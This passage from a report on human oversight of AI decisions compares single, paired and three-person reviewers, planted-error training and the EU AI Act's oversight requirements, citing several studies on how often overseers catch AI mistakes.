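| Two, either can reject, mistakes correlated at 0.5 | 72 | about 130 |
| Three, majority decides, independent mistakes | about 65 | about 25 |

Much of the pair's advantage comes from rejecting more outputs. Under the signal detection model, a single overseer suspicious enough to reject 19% of sound outputs would catch about 74% of the flawed ones. Compared with one overseer who rejects as many sound outputs as the pair, the second person therefore adds about 10 percentage points to the catch rate when mistakes are independent, and less than 4 when they are correlated. The panel of three catches only a few more errors than one person but raises far fewer false alarms, which suits work where rejecting a sound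 output does serious harm.

Mixing styles helps only if overseers with different styles miss different errors. A spontaneous overseer might overlook mistakes near the end of a long answer, while a dependent one might overlook mistakes that the AI states confidently. In the example, lowering the correlation between misses by 0.1 would raise the pair's catch rate by 2.4 percentage points. No published experiment appears to have paired overseers by GDMS or MDMQ scores and measured whether their misses overlapped less.

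Balancing could also mean accepting a weaker checker for variety. Suppose the second overseer catches 50% of errors instead of 60%. The mixed pair would catch more errors than the original pair only if the correlation between the two overseers' misses fell from 0.5 to below about 0.33. Given how weakly styles predict performance, an employer has little reason to expect such a large drop.

Simply pairing two people is not a reliable solution. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes a flight-simulator study in which crews were as prone as individuals to accept an automated system's mistakes, possibly because people who work together influence each other, so their judgments are not independent.

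Whether the two checks happen in sequence or in parallel may matter for the same reason. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, distinguishes the two. In a sequential review, the second person sees the first person's decision, which allows careful reflection but may sway their judgment. In a parallel review, neither person knows what the other decided. An employer that wanted the benefit of different styles would do better with parallel reviews.

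### Combining independent judgments

The tie-breaking method that Berger and colleagues simulated also keeps people's judgments independent of the AI. Averaged over ten datasets, it was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. It needed a second person to break the tie in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The result was much less favourable for catching errors. The method was about 10 points more accurate than direct advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. The method might suit a company that wants the most correct decisions overall better than a hospital that mainly fears rare, dangerous AI errors.

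These data also suggest choosing the second person by skill. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without AI, Berger and colleagues grouped participants by their unaided accuracy. The table shows how much better or worse the tie-breaking method did than direct AI advice.

| First person's skill | With a low-skilled tie-breaker | With a high-skilled tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
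| Low | −1 point | +17 points |
| Middle | −3.3 points | +9.7 points |
| High | −2.9 points | +5.6 points |

The tie-breaker's skill made a difference of 8 to 18 points, far more than the formula predicts for screening by style. Because the tie-breaker sees only the disputed cases, an employer could reserve its best checkers for that role instead of trying to hire only excellent checkers.

### Warnings, guidance and planted errors

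Employers can also try to make their existing overseers more careful. Kupfer and colleagues tested two kinds of instruction with 93 people, mostly psychology students. For each of two jobs, participants used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Some participants read a warning that such systems make errors. Others read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to justify it.

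The warning made people check more. In the first task, the warned group opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 in the group that received only basic instructions. The warned group also rated their own decisions more highly but did not choose significantly more of the right applicants. The reminder about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or accuracy.

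Across all participants, those who checked more chose better (correlations of up to 0.49), so the result for the warning is surprising. Perhaps people who check thoroughly by habit also know what to look for, while a warning only makes people open more pages. The task was also too easy to reveal much, since every group chose more than four of the five right applicants on average, and a harder task might have shown a benefit from the warning.

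Overseers also need to know what counts as an error. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans with AI support. One AI system ignored gender and nationality, while another used them and favoured men and Germans. Participants knew which kind they had but followed both equally often. In later interviews and workshops, they asked for better guidance on when to overrule an AI and said they put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair. Choosing overseers with a more rational style would not solve either problem.

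Planted errors give overseers practice as well as warnings. Airport security software already inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. TechDispatch recommends this method to keep people alert when real failures are rare. Kupfer and colleagues also suggest planting errors in AI systems and pointing out the ones people miss, because experiencing a failure can change behaviour more than reading about one.

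An employer would have to remove any planted errors that overseers missed before they could do harm. To estimate each person's sensitivity and criterion, it would need to count both the planted errors they caught and the outputs known to be sound that they rejected. Under the assumptions used earlier, forty planted errors per person would give a fairly reliable score. The employer could then give extra training to people who missed many errors and send the riskiest outputs to those who missed few, without asking anyone how they usually make decisions.

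Planted errors could also make feedback safer. Feedback on a usually reliable AI can make people more likely to miss its errors, but planted errors would regularly remind overseers that an answer could be wrong.

### What official texts ask of overseers

The AI Act doesn't mention decision-making styles. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. In most cases where AI is used to identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people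 must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products. Organisations must already support the development of AI literacy among staff who work with AI systems.

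The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch, which does not offer legal interpretation, describes a good overseer as someone who intends to make the system's decisions fair and harmless and has the expertise to judge them. It adds that deadlines, costs and profit targets can weaken good intentions. It also recommends auditing how often overseers agree with a system, and cites a Spanish audit which found that police officers followed an algorithm's assessment of domestic violence risk in 95% of cases. High agreement alone does not prove poor oversight, since the algorithm may usually have been right.

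Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a fuller account. They argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power means that the person can change what the system does or what results from it.
- Epistemic access means that they know enough about the situation, including the risk and how to reduce it.
- Self-control means that they can decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or boredom may prevent.
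- Fitting intentions means that they want to reduce the risk.

The conditions come from philosophical and legal analysis, not from an experiment, but they help show where decision style might matter. It may affect self-control, since an avoidant person may find it harder to act on a doubt, and intentions, since a buckpasser may not want the responsibility. No decision style gives a person the power to stop a system or the knowledge to recognise its errors.

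Sterz and colleagues discuss personal factors including training, expertise, conscientiousness, exhaustion, motivation and the tendency to over-trust automation. Conscientiousness, the habit of being orderly and self-disciplined, comes closest to a decision style. They also warn that accountability can backfire, because overseers who must file a report for each override may let a doubtful output pass, especially if they fear that they can't explain their objection. An employer could remove that obstacle for every overseer by making it as easy to reject an output as to accept it.
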